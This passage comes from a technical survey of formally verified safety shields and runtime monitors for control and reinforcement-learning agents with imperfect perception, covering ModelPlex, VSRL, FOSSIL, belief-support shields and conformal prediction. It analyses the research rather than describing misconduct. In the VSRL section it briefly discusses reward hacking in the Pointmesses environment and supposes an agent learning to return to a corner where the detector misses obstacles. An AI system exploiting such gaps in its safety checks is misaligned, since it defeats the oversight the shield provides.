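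In simulations with exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error in the water tank, 94% of the steps that passed were free of violations, and 93% of the violation-free steps passed. For the train, the figures were 100% and 98%. The missed violations in the water tank are expected, because a monitor that tolerates sensor error must also tolerate real deviations of the same size. Mitsch and Platzer did not simulate the road traffic and robot monitors, which were the hardest to derive. There is also little evidence from realistic driving software. Ishii notes that earlier applications of ModelPlex to autonomous vehicles had used only simple simulators.

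### Where the error bound comes from

Everything so far assumes ε is known. Mitsch and colleagues suggest taking it from the sensor's specification or measuring it in experiments. They also allow a bound from a probability distribution, such as two standard deviations, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability.

That probability can be low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of readings overstate the gap by more than two standard deviations. A vehicle that decides twice a second takes 120 readings a minute, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such overstatement is about 94%. Most of these overstatements would do no harm, because the vehicle is not always close to the limit, but the theorem no longer covers a run that contains one.

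For a learned perception map there is no specification to consult. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, let the bound depend on the reading z, so that it can be tight for some readings and loose for others. They work with a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is non-negative exactly where the system is safe. A control command u is acceptable if it keeps h from falling too fast, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe region. To allow for error, they evaluate this condition at the estimated state and demand a surplus of

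ε(z) · (L₁ + L₂‖u‖)

where L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the terms of the condition vary with the state. Stronger commands need a larger surplus because their effect depends more on where the system really is. Dean and colleagues use the condition to work out how much perception error is tolerable and to guide the collection of training data, and they tested it on a simulated Segway. They assume that every reading determines the state uniquely, which rules out the still image that leaves the speed open. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) points out that a learned map's error function is unknown, and questions whether a fixed bound survives inputs unlike the training data.

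Mitsch and Platzer assume that no sensor reading is ever off by more than ε, and they leave outliers to sensor fusion, the software that combines readings from several sensors. The effect of a single outlier depends on its size. Suppose a vehicle with an exact speedometer brakes from 12 to 10 m/s while the true gap shrinks from 24.5 m to 19 m. The first gap reading is 25.5 m, which is within the bound of ε = 1 m, so the model predicts that the next will be near 20 m. If the sensor reports 30 m instead, the monitor raises an alarm and the vehicle keeps braking, so nothing bad happens.

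A reading of 21.9 m is more dangerous. It is 2.9 m too high but within 2 m of the prediction, so the monitor accepts it. It also exceeds 21.375 m, so the vehicle accelerates and later hits the obstacle at 3.3 m/s. Keeping a history doesn't help here, because the rolling estimator would put the gap between 20.9 and 21 m, which excludes the true value, and would carry that mistake into the following steps.

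### How worst cases add up

Each error needs its own margin, and the proof has to assume that all the errors take their worst values at once. The table applies the margins of Mitsch and colleagues to the braking example at a measured speed of 10 m/s. Each row includes the margins from the rows above it.

| Allowance | Measured gap needed to accelerate |
|---|---|
| None (exact state) | 20.375 m |
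| Gap reading up to 1 m too high | 21.375 m |
| Speed reading up to 1 m/s too low | 24.75 m |
| Brakes as weak as 80% of their rated strength | 29.25 m |
| Obstacle approaching at up to 1 m/s | 33.5 m |

The extra 13 m may be acceptable on an open road but not indoors, as Mitsch and colleagues' figures for moving obstacles suggest. One of their robots may drive at up to 0.61 m/s when a stationary obstacle is 0.25 m away. If obstacles can move at up to 1 m/s, the limit drops to 0.12 m/s, and for a robot that accelerates harder and reacts more slowly among faster obstacles, it drops to zero. By the same formula, sensor error also lowers the limit. A position error of up to 0.1 m would reduce the first robot's limit from 0.61 to 0.45 m/s, and an error of 0.25 m would stop it.

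Monitoring software has a similar problem. According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most tools that monitor streams of sensor data ignore measurement uncertainty and may give false confidence, while an existing interval-based tool is too pessimistic. Intervals are pessimistic partly because they lose track of shared errors. If a sensor always reads 0.8 m too long, the difference between two of its readings is exactly right, but interval arithmetic that allows each reading an error of up to ε gives the difference an error of up to 2ε.

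On a straight road, the worst possible state is the one with the smallest gap and the highest speed. A robot that can steer has no single worst case. If it may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of an obstacle's centre, swerving left is best in one case and swerving right in the other. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, sort existing safety filters by how they deal with this problem. Some evaluate the safety condition at the estimate and add a margin, as Dean and colleagues do, and these tend to permit collisions as the error grows. Others look for one command that is safe in every possible state, and these become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer.

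Rober and colleagues propose a compromise filter that takes the worst case over all possible states for the motion that happens regardless of the command, but evaluates the command's effect only at the estimate. This leaves a gap in the proof, which a quick check of the chosen command can often close. If the command passes, the safety condition holds in the true state. They also trained a neural network to imitate this filter and then to be less cautious. The network has no formal guarantee, but in a test on a four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted, the robot completed the course with the network and hit an obstacle with a standard filter.

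## Learning from images behind a verified shield

A margin for sensor error has to apply to a measured quantity, such as a gap in metres, but a camera delivers only pixels. Hunt and colleagues' Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL; preprint 2020, published 2021) uses an object detector to turn each image into positions, then runs a shield with a dL proof on those positions. They present it as a first approach to enforcing formal safety rules on policies that learn directly from images.

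In VSRL, the detector ψ extracts the positions of the safety-relevant objects from each image, and the shield checks the proposed action against those positions. The policy network receives the same image in full and learns from it as in ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

Hunt and colleagues point out that earlier work on shielded learning assumed the reward depends on the same symbolic state as the safety rule. The designer then has to name and locate everything that earns reward. In VSRL, the designer lists only the objects that matter for safety. In one of the test games, the agent should collect Xs and avoid Os. The detector reports the agent and the Os, and the policy must learn from the pixels that Xs earn a point. If the policy misses an X, the agent loses that point, whereas if the detector misses an O, the result can be a safety violation. The safety guarantee therefore depends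 on much less perception than the task does.

### FOSSIL, the template-matching forerunner

Fulton and colleagues had already tried this division in a system called FOSSIL, which finds objects by template matching. A person labels the objects in one frame of a game, and the software searches every new frame for regions that resemble them. *Formally safe symbolic reinforcement learning on visual inputs*, an IBM patent by the same four researchers filed in December 2019, describes the method in the most detail. The method compares features from a pretrained image network instead of raw pixels, and it reports an object wherever the match score exceeds both a threshold and the neighboring scores.

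Each safety rule pairs a condition with the actions it forbids. In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird collects seed while avoiding a coyote and a car. One rule forbids moving right when the coyote is less than 31 pixels to the right and less than 6 pixels higher or lower. With the bird at (100, 124) and the coyote at (130, 129), the differences are 30 and 5 pixels, so the bird may only go left, up or down. If the matcher places the coyote one pixel too far to the right, the rule no longer applies and the bird is allowed to move right, toward the coyote.

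A human expert wrote these rules, and nobody proved them. IBM also describes a variant that learns the rules from experience, and Fulton and colleagues call their version of this idea FOSSIL+. Suppose the agent has observed that moving right shifts it by 1 to 5 pixels and that an obstacle always moves 2 pixels left. It may then move right only when the obstacle is more than 7 pixels away. In exploratory experiments, these learned rules worked far better than rules based on prior modelling. But they check only one step ahead, which isn't enough for anything with momentum. In the braking example, a one-step check would let a vehicle with a 15 m gap accelerate, although it must brake immediately to stay safe.

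FOSSIL's results depended on how accurately the matcher located objects. In the game of Xs and Os, it located every object perfectly, and the agent never broke a safety rule during training. In Road Runner, the matcher was noisy, and IBM reports that safety held in "the vast majority" of training episodes, significantly more often than without the shield.

The shielded agent also earned less reward in Road Runner, partly because a bird that dies collecting seed near the end of the first level scores more than one that survives. The rest of the difference arose because the researchers had widened the safety distances, partly to cope with the noisy matcher, and this kept the bird too far from the car to lure the coyote under it.

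### A detector trained on pasted pictures

VSRL replaced template matching with a small neural network based on CenterNet, a detector that looks for the centres of objects. The network has to work before the agent takes its first action, because the shield protects the agent from the start of training. Letting the agent explore to collect labelled images would therefore be unsafe. Hunt and colleagues instead took one picture of each object and one background, and pasted the objects onto the background at random positions with random flips and rotations. Because the program set each object's position, it could label the images automatically. Each training round used 20,000 new images.

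The network divides the image into cells of four by four pixels. For each type of object, it estimates the probability that a cell contains the object's centre. A cell counts as a detection if this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring cell scores higher. The network also outputs the offset from the cell to the centre's exact pixel.

This procedure can misplace an object by a few pixels or miss it entirely. A hazard that scores 0.49 is left off the list of detected hazards, so the shield doesn't check it. Two hazards of the same type with centres in neighbouring cells will normally produce one detection. The detector also doesn't report speeds, so for the three environments with moving vehicles or robots, Hunt and colleagues assume separate sensors for the agent's speed and heading. Only the published version mentions this assumption. VSRL therefore still relies on something close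 to an oracle for motion, though it no longer needs one for positions.

### The shield, and what the agent learns behind it

At each step, the policy maps the image z to a proposed action a. The detector computes the estimated state ŝ = ψ(z), and the shield evaluates φ(ŝ, a). If the action passes, the agent executes it. Otherwise, the algorithm picks uniformly at random from the actions that pass. The agent then receives the next image and the reward.

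KeYmaera X proves the underlying rule before training starts, so the runtime check is plain arithmetic. According to Hunt and colleagues, the check's size grows only linearly with the number of object types. Detection takes more computing, but CenterNet handles 52 to 142 frames a second. Proving a rule for a new environment is hard, because the general problem is undecidable and the proof often needs human help. According to the documentation for the code, IBM's *vsrl framework*, users often have to translate the verified rule into Python by hand, and no proof covers that step.

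VSRL replaces a blocked action with a permitted one chosen at random, while FOSSIL rescales the probabilities of the permitted actions. Suppose the policy gives probability 0.5 to accelerating, 0.3 to braking and 0.2 to steering away, and the shield blocks acceleration. FOSSIL rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. VSRL splits the blocked 0.5 equally between them, which gives 0.55 and 0.45. Hunt and colleagues object to rescaling because the executed action then no longer comes from the distribution that the agent learned, which may disturb training. In VSRL the learning algorithm runs unchanged, and the shield acts as part of the environment, which responds to a blocked action as if the agent had chosen a permitted one at random.

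This view leads to their results on learning. Let E be the original environment and E′ the one with the shield built in. For any policy π′ in E′, define a policy π in E that never picks a blocked action:

π(a | z) = π′(a | z) + (1/n) · (total probability that π′ gives to blocked actions)

Here a is one of the n permitted actions. Hunt and colleagues prove that π in E yields the same transition probabilities and expected reward as π′ in E′.

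According to the preprint's second theorem, if a learning algorithm converges to the best policy in E, then with the shield it converges to the best safe policy. The proof does not establish this, because it compares only the best policies of the two environments, and an algorithm that converges in one could fail to converge in the other.

In the published version, Hunt and colleagues replaced the claim with two narrower theorems. One is that the difference in expected reward between two policies in E′ equals the difference between their counterparts in E. The other is that any optimal policy in E′, combined with the shield's corrections, is optimal among the safe policies in E. They add that existing convergence results carry over if they do not rely on specific properties of the original environment.

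In these theorems, a policy is "safe" if every action it takes passes φ on the estimated state. The shield can therefore rule out a better policy that is actually safe if it is overcautious, or allow an unsafe policy if the detector misses a hazard.

The theorems also do not guarantee that the trained network is safe without the shield. In the braking example, the vehicle has only two actions. When the shield blocks acceleration, it always substitutes braking, so proposing "accelerate" has the same effect as proposing "brake". If the best behaviour is to accelerate whenever the shield allows it, a network that always proposes acceleration would be optimal in E′ but would crash without the shield. Hunt and colleagues chose random replacement partly to discourage such behaviour, since it makes the outcome of a blocked action less predictable, but it has no effect here because braking is the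 only permitted action left.

FOSSIL tested whether penalizing the agent for proposing blocked actions would teach it the safety rule, using the game of Xs and Os. IBM reports that the penalty reduced performance both on the original task and on a version where the Os were made larger after training, so that the safety rules no longer kept the agent far enough away. There is therefore little reason to expect the policy to avoid the hazard by itself if the detector fails.

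### Four assumptions and a theorem about safety

The safety theorem rests on four assumptions, given here in the symbols used so far:

1. **Bounded detection error.** Every detected position lies within ε of the true one, so ‖ψ(z)ᵢ − oᵢ‖ ≤ ε, where oᵢ is the true position of object i. The preprint adds that the designer knows an upper limit on the number of objects.
2. **A safe start and no stuck states.** The initial states are safe, and every state that the agent reaches by safe actions offers at least one more safe action.
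3. **A correct dynamics model.** If an action can lead from image z to image z′, the model allows a move from ψ(z) to a set of states that includes ψ(z′).
4. **A correct controller model.** An abstract description of the agent's choices, such as "brake when too close, otherwise do anything", covers everything the agent can do, again in terms of ψ(z).

By Theorem 1 in the preprint, safe(ψ(z)) is true at every step of a run if these assumptions hold throughout and the shield algorithm selects every action. The proof is the usual induction on an invariant J, but applied to the estimates. If ψ(z) satisfies J, the third and fourth assumptions imply that the next estimate ψ(z′) is a state the model can reach from ψ(z) in one round. The dL proof shows that J holds in all such states.

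The proof does not use the error bound ε, so it would hold even for a detector with very large errors, provided its estimates changed in a way that the model allows. The published version states the theorem more broadly, as "VSRL will remain safe" under the stated conditions, but its proof also ends with a conclusion about the estimated state.

VSRL has no runtime check on the third assumption either, because Hunt and colleagues keep the controller monitor from Fulton and Platzer's shield but leave out the model monitor.

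### Results in four simulated environments

The unshielded comparison was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. VSRL used the same algorithm behind the shield. There were four environments:

- **XO** is the game of Xs and Os. An X is worth 1 point, an O costs 1 point, and each step costs 0.01.
- **Cruise control** has one car following another, which must neither hit the leader nor fall too far behind.
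- **Goal finding** starts a robot at a random place, from which it must reach a goal. The episode ends if it hits an obstacle.
- **Pointmesses** rewards a robot for cleaning up messes. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes take its place, so a collision can create more reward to collect.

Hunt and colleagues report the same numbers as the published version for every environment except XO. The numbers are medians over at least four training runs.

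| Environment | PPO: final reward | PPO: unsafe actions | VSRL: final reward | VSRL: unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO (preprint) | 10.5 | 7,500 | 10.5 | 0 |
| XO (published) | 10 | 14,108 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

Hunt and colleagues state that VSRL encountered no unsafe states in any environment, which a median of zero alone would not establish. The shield also nearly doubled the reward in cruise control, where the best policy is also safe. For XO, the conclusion differs between versions of the paper. The shield did not reduce reward in the preprint, while in the published version reward was 4.5 points higher with the shield. Neither version explains the change.

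The other two environments provide less evidence about how much reward is lost to safety, because both agents struggled to learn the tasks. Pointmesses was meant to show that the shield prevents reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. But PPO hit many obstacles there and finished with a negative reward, so the experiment doesn't show the shield stopping an agent that had learned to hack the reward.

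The zero violation counts are good evidence that the shield works when detection works, but little evidence of what happens when detection fails. Hunt and colleagues stress that VSRL stayed safe despite detection errors within ε, yet they give no measured value of ε for any environment. The scenes are visually simple and the objects always have the same size, so detection is about as easy as it could be for a detector trained on pasted pictures of those objects. None of the four environments is Road Runner, the game in which FOSSIL's noisy matcher allowed violations.

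### From the estimated state to the true one

The shield needs a margin for perception error so that a safe estimated state implies a safe real one, and this margin is easy to get wrong. The detector locates both the agent and the hazard, so if each position can be off by ε, the distance between them can be off by 2ε. With errors of up to 3 pixels, for instance, an estimated distance of 5 pixels is compatible with a collision. Using the ε from the first assumption as the margin would therefore cover only half of the possible error. The worked example by Hunt and colleagues avoids this mistake by limiting the perception error to half the margin.

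The margin does not help satisfy the third assumption, which is about the change from one estimate to the next. Hunt and colleagues note that this assumption will hold if the model is accurate and the shield selects every action. That would be true with a state oracle, but a detector's estimates can jitter between frames and break the assumption even when every error stays below ε.

Loosening the model to fix this, by letting each new estimate differ from the predicted one by up to 2ε, makes the theorem unprovable. Take a parked vehicle with an estimated gap of 5 m and ε = 1 m. The loosened model lets the estimated gap fall by 2 m at every step, from 5 to 3 to 1 to −1, so it contains a run in which the parked vehicle hits the obstacle after three steps. No controller can prevent that, because the vehicle is already standing still. Real estimates could never drift like this, since each must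 stay within 1 m of a true gap that doesn't change, but the loosened model leaves out the true gap and therefore this limit.

The sound repair is to keep the true and measured positions as separate variables, as Mitsch and colleagues do in their robot models. The induction then runs over the true state. The third assumption becomes the usual one that the physics follows the model, the proof now needs the bound ε, and it shows that the true state is safe. The running system could stay almost the same, with the margin included in φ. So the gap seems to be much more a fault in how Hunt and colleagues formulated the theorem than in the design.

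Jitter can also violate the second assumption. In the worked example, every acceleration must pass the distance test, including full braking, so an estimate that is slightly too short can leave the algorithm with no acceleration to pick as a replacement. The second assumption rules out this case but provides no way to avoid it. The remedy is to exempt full braking from the test, as Mitsch and colleagues do.

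Even after these repairs, the detector must still satisfy the first assumption by finding every hazard in every frame and placing it within ε. A tolerant model monitor like that of Mitsch and Platzer could catch some failures, such as a hazard that suddenly jumps across the image, and software could raise an alarm when a hazard vanishes. Neither check would help with a hazard that the detector never found.

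### Are the assumptions mild?

The published version no longer calls the four assumptions mild. It describes the bound on detection error as "strong" because, as of 2021, there was no method for verifying that an object detector's errors stay within a bound and no compelling evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways modern detectors fail. It also claims to make "more realistic" assumptions about oracle access, whereas the preprint claimed to avoid "unrealistic assumptions".

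Hunt and colleagues still defend the approach, arguing that nobody can guarantee safety without some assumption about how the vision system can fail, and that bounded error is at least one of the most common failures. A designer who has a better description of a particular detector's faults could use it in place of ε. In both versions, they concede that absolute safety with untrusted perception is "epistemologically challenging".

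A proof about the world can't start from images alone, because something has to connect the image to the world. Assuming that the detector's error is bounded provides that connection, but a single missed object breaks the assumption, and a detector that drops everything below a score of 0.5 will sometimes miss one. The assumption is plausible for a simulated game with a fixed background and hazards that always look alike. IBM warns that visually complex environments, such as the real world, would need a good pretrained detector. Deliberate attacks could also break the assumption, and Hunt and colleagues suggest adversarial robustness tools for the detector as a next step.

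VSRL replaces an exact oracle with a detector that has a tolerance of ε. The detector stays fixed while the policy network changes constantly during training, so a team can test the detector once and reuse the result for every policy trained with it. This partly answers the complaint by Fulton and colleagues that purely statistical safety cases have to be redone after each modification.

However, the test images must resemble what the agent will encounter, and a learning agent influences what it encounters. Suppose the detector in pointmesses missed obstacles in one corner of the room. The shield would not prevent collisions there, and because collisions create new messes to clean up, the agent would have an incentive to keep returning.

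Later descriptions of this line of work sometimes omit the condition on perception. The abstract of Hunt's doctoral thesis, *Utilization and Synthesis of Symbolic World Models* (2024), presents VSRL as a way to ensure that a policy is safe during both training and deployment, without mentioning the detector's error bound. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues use the same logic but address unknown dynamics, and their train controller still treats its position and speed readings as exact.

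Fulton and colleagues had identified part of what a stronger result would need. Many important properties of a vision system concern sequences of images. For example, an object should not vanish while the camera points at it, and its apparent motion should be physically possible. At the time, verification tools for image networks could handle large inputs but did not account for how images change over time. Tools such as KeYmaera X could verify systems that change over time, but their typical models had 10 to 15 differential equations and no images.

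## Tracking every state the agent could be in

An error bound helps little when several true states produce the same reading, as with the still image that fits both 10 m/s and 12 m/s. In a building with identical corridors, a robot's estimate of "corridor 1" is either exactly right or wrong by the distance between the corridors.

A shield can instead track every state that fits what the agent has done and observed so far. These states form the belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives more than zero probability. The idea is older than shielded learning. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) uses it to turn a game with a hidden state into one with a visible state, by treating each set of possible states as a single state in the new game.

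### Updating the support

Suppose the support is B, the agent takes action a, and it then observes o. The new support is

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(o | s′, a) > 0 }

*Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) describes how to update B, the set of states the agent could be in. The update collects every state that the action could lead to from any state in B, then keeps only those that fit the new observation. Bayes' rule does the same with probabilities, but here it only matters whether each probability is zero. The designer therefore has to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. Mitsch and Platzer's rolling estimator works similarly with intervals.

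If B contains the true state and the model includes everything that can happen, B′ also contains the true state. An action that is safe in every state in the support is therefore safe in the true state. This restores the premise that was lost without the state oracle.

### Two cells that look the same

A cleaning robot starts in one of two alcoves, A or B, which look identical to its camera. Alcove A has a charger to the north and a staircase to the south. In B, their positions are swapped. Cell C, east of A, has a red wall, and cell D, east of B, has a blue wall. From C or D, the robot can only go back west. It must never fall down the stairs, and it should reach the charger.

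Suppose the robot is in fact in A:

| Action | Observation | Support afterwards | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | plain wall | {A, B} | east |
| east | red wall | {C} | west |
| west | plain wall | {A} | north, east |
| north | charger | {charger} | |

At the start, the shield blocks north because it would lead to the stairs from B, and south because it would lead to them from A. East is safe from both alcoves, and once the robot has moved east, the wall colour shows which one it came from. When the robot returns, the camera image is the same as at the start, but the shield now allows north. A shield that used only the current image would have to make the same choice both times, so it would either block the way to the charger forever or risk letting the robot reach the stairs.

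### Winning supports

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) calls a support winning if some policy that relies only on past actions and observations reaches a bad state with probability 0 and a good state with probability 1. The support {A, B} is winning because of the coloured walls. If both walls were white, {A} and {B} would each still be winning but {A, B} would not, so it isn't enough to check the possible states one at a time. Every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, because the same policy still works.

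The definition mentions probabilities, yet the probabilities inside the support make no difference. For a given policy, the chance of reaching a bad state is

Σ b(s) · Pr(bad state | start in s)

where the sum runs over the states in the support. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. Each possible state must therefore carry no risk at all, whether the belief gives it a weight of 0.49 or 0.0001. The size of the transition probabilities doesn't matter either, because the agent has some chance of reaching a bad state exactly when a finite sequence of possible steps leads there.

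For the good state, suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip, so it may stay in its alcove when it tries to go east. It then sees a plain wall, the support stays {A, B}, and it tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks toward zero as k grows for any p above zero. A smaller p only makes the expected wait longer. The wait has no upper limit, and an endless run of slips is conceivable but has probability zero, which is why researchers say the robot reaches the charger "almost surely" rather than "surely".

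None of this carries over to a rule such as "the risk must stay below 1%". For that, the weights matter.

### The shield, and which modelling errors it tolerates

The winning supports together form the maximal winning region. A shield may use a smaller region, as long as the agent can stay inside it and still reach a good state. The shield allows an action only if every support that could result from it lies in the region. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined such shields with deep reinforcement learning.

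Junges and colleagues state that an agent restricted to the allowed actions never reaches a bad state. A shield that only rules out bad states may still let the agent get stuck, so they compute regions from which the agent can also reach a good state. The shield still cannot force the agent to make progress, so the cleaning robot could move between A and C forever without breaking a rule. To reach a good state with probability 1, the agent's policy must also be fair, meaning that in any situation that keeps recurring, it keeps trying every allowed action. A policy that gives each allowed action a positive probability is fair, and Junges and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning policies are therefore fair.

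Two further theorems concern a shield computed from an imperfect model. If the model has exactly the right set of possible transitions, with any positive probabilities, the full guarantee holds in the real environment. If the model also includes transitions that cannot happen, the agent still never reaches a bad state, but it may not reach a good one, because the route on which the shield relies may not exist. (The sentence that introduces this second result puts the condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition is correct.)

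| Error in the model | Never reaches a bad state | Reaches a good state with probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities, none wrongly zero | holds | holds |
| Includes an impossible transition | holds | can fail |
| Omits a possible transition | can fail | can fail |
| Omits a possible observation | can fail | can fail |

The last row matters most for a learned perception map. Carr and colleagues let the model differ from the environment only in its transitions and rewards, so they assume it correctly lists which observations each state can produce. Suppose the robot is in D and its vision system misreads the blue wall as red. The update removes D from the support, leaving {C}. When the robot goes back west, the support becomes {A} and the shield allows north, but the robot is in B, where north leads to the stairs.

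Some omissions can be detected because no state fits the new observation and the support becomes empty, but every observation in this run looks normal, so this omission goes unnoticed.

### Computing the winning region

A model with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) showed that deciding whether an agent can almost surely reach a good state is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can always solve this problem in exponential time, but none can solve it in polynomial time for every model. A winning policy may also need memory exponential in the number of states.

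Weaker guarantees are harder to compute. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) lists the known results for problems with no time limit. In general, no algorithm can approximate the agent's best achievable chance of success, or decide whether the agent can bring that chance arbitrarily close to 1. Both problems become solvable in exponential time if, whenever the agent enters a state, it has some chance of learning exactly which state it is in.

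Junges and colleagues avoid listing all the supports by using a solver for logical constraints to look for simple policies that win from some of them. The method then builds on the policies it has already found. For the cleaning robot, it could first find "north at a plain wall, west at a red one", which wins from {A} and {C}. The mirror-image policy wins from {B} and {D}. From {A, B}, the robot can then go east and follow whichever earlier policy fits the colour. The method may miss some winning supports, in which case the shield blocks more than it has to but remains safe.

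The method was tested on 12 grid problems. The smallest had only 37 states but about 1.1 billion supports, and one with 816 states had about 8 × 10²⁵. The method finished on all 12 within the 15-minute limit, while a standard model checker applied to the supports finished on three.

### What the shield does for a learning agent

Carr and colleagues used six of these grid problems. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze without knowing its exact starting cell or how far each move will take it, and it can observe only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or neither. In Refuel, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery must not run out of energy. Evade, Avoid and Intercept involve other moving robots that the agent can see only partly or track only roughly. In Rocks, the agent must find out which rocks are dangerous to collect. Computing the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds.

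They trained agents with five deep learning algorithms: DQN, double DQN, PPO, a discrete version of SAC, and REINFORCE. The table shows the number of violations for REINFORCE in 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six problems. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
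| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The theorems predict these zeros because the shield's model matched the simulated environment. The simulations did not test what happens when the model omits a transition or the perception system misreads an observation.

The last two rows show how much the agent itself had learned about acting safely. When the shield is switched off suddenly, the agent takes actions whose consequences it has never experienced, because the shield had always blocked them. To phase the shield out, Carr and colleagues applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent occasionally took an unsafe action and received the penalty. This removed most but not all of the violations, so the trained policy still has no safety guarantee without the shield.

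Carr and colleagues also gave unshielded agents the belief support as an extra input. This often sped up learning, though less than the shield did, and it did not keep the agents safe. The support summarizes the past by telling the agent where it might be, but the agent still has to try an action to learn that it can lead to a trap. In one Obstacle run, an unshielded DQN agent estimated the value of moving south at 784 and moving west at 733. It went south, which risked a collision in some of the cells it might have been in but was better in the others, and it hit a trap two moves later. In Obstacle, even an unshielded agent given both the support and the list of actions the shield would allow did far worse than a shielded agent given only the plain observation.

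The shield also helped agents find rare rewards. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. In Evade, the shield only raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to 8%. In Refuel, the shield made performance worse when episodes were very short, because an unshielded agent could often reach the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded one turned back to recharge and ran out of time.

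### Splitting a large problem into parts

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) divides the work on large models by splitting a building into rooms and computing a winning region for each. The computation works backward from the goal, so an exit counts as a success in a room's shield only if the next room's winning region contains it.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) applies a similar idea to learning agents. The paper divides each grid into quadrants. When another robot is also moving, it uses 16 parts, one for each combination of the two robots' quadrants. Each part also includes the states one step beyond its border, which it treats as end points. At runtime, each local shield tracks the possible states in its own part, and the agent may take an action only if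 all the local shields allow it. The paper proves that the combined shield never lets the agent reach a bad state.

However, the theorem does not rule out stuck states. A local shield that treats everything beyond the border as an end point may let a vehicle cross too fast for the next shield to stop it safely. Sheng and colleagues designed their backward method to avoid this.

Splitting cut the computing time from 598 to 55 seconds on an Obstacle maze with 101 states, and from 1,510 to 213 seconds on an Evade problem with 10,368 states, the largest that the undivided method could solve. The split method also solved an Intercept problem with 49,235 states and an Evade problem too large for the software to build as a whole. The reported sizes support about a fivefold increase in solvable problem size, rather than the two orders of magnitude the paper describes, though the size of the last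 Evade problem is unknown.

Agents with the split shields committed no violations. During learning, they succeeded in 75% of their runs, compared with 90% for agents with the undivided shield and 25% for agents without a shield. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent reached 95%. The researchers chose the divisions by hand but suggest that software could instead look for weakly connected regions of the model.

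### When an unlikely state blocks everything

The main objection to these shields is that they ignore how likely each state is. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* points out that they block an action if it is unsafe in any possible state, whether that state has probability 0.0001 or 0.49.

Tracking every possible state is correct for a guarantee that a violation never happens, because even tiny risks add up over a long run. The approximate beliefs that many planners use are risky for the same reason. Sheng and colleagues built their shields into a planner that represents the belief by a sample of possible states, and they warn that the sample can miss an unsafe state. With 1,000 independent samples, a state of probability 0.0001 is absent about 90% of the time.

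But this strictness can make the shield useless when perception is imperfect. Suppose the cleaning robot identifies the wall colour correctly 99.99% of the time, and the model lists both readings as possible in both cells. After a red reading, the support is {C, D}, and after the return west it is {A, B} again. If the robot makes the trip ten times and sees red each time, the odds in favour of A are about 10⁴⁰ to 1, assuming independent errors, but the shield still blocks north. The support {A, B} is no longer winning, and the robot never gets to charge.

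If a perception system can give any output in any state, observations never remove any state from the support. The designer must then either omit rare errors from the model, in which case the theorem no longer applies, or accept a shield that may block every useful action.

Tests in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* show that the performance of a support-based shield depends heavily on the problem. In a version of Obstacle with noisy observations, about 98 to 99% of runs under such a shield ended in a stuck state, and in an aircraft-taxiing problem no support was winning. In a pole-balancing task, where each observation nearly identifies the state, the shield did about as well as the alternatives.

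Belief supports therefore work much better with sensors that can rule out states for certain, such as a bumper that cannot register contact in open space, than with image classifiers. A designer could drop states below some small probability to allow the agent more actions, but the remaining set, like a prediction set, would contain the true state only with some probability, so the method could no longer guarantee that the agent never acts unsafely.

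## Prediction sets with a chosen coverage

A prediction set, unlike a belief support, leaves out unlikely states, so it sometimes misses the true one. The designer chooses its coverage, 1 − α, which is the probability that the set contains the true state. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for building such sets for any perception map, without a model of the map's errors.

### From scores to sets

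The method needs calibration examples, which are sensor readings that were not used to train the perception network and whose true state the designer knows. Each example receives a score, with higher scores for worse predictions. For a classifier, a common score is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state.

Suppose a network looks at images from a taxiing aircraft and decides whether the aircraft is left of the centreline, on it or right of it. Nine calibration images yield these scores, in increasing order:

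0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.55, 0.90

With N examples, the threshold q is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 80% coverage, this is the eighth smallest score, 0.55. The prediction set for a new image contains every state whose score is at most q, which here means every state the network gives a probability of at least 0.45. The table shows the sets for an image that the network rates as 0.62 left, 0.33 centre and 0.05 right.

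| Coverage | Place of the threshold | Lowest probability kept | Prediction set |
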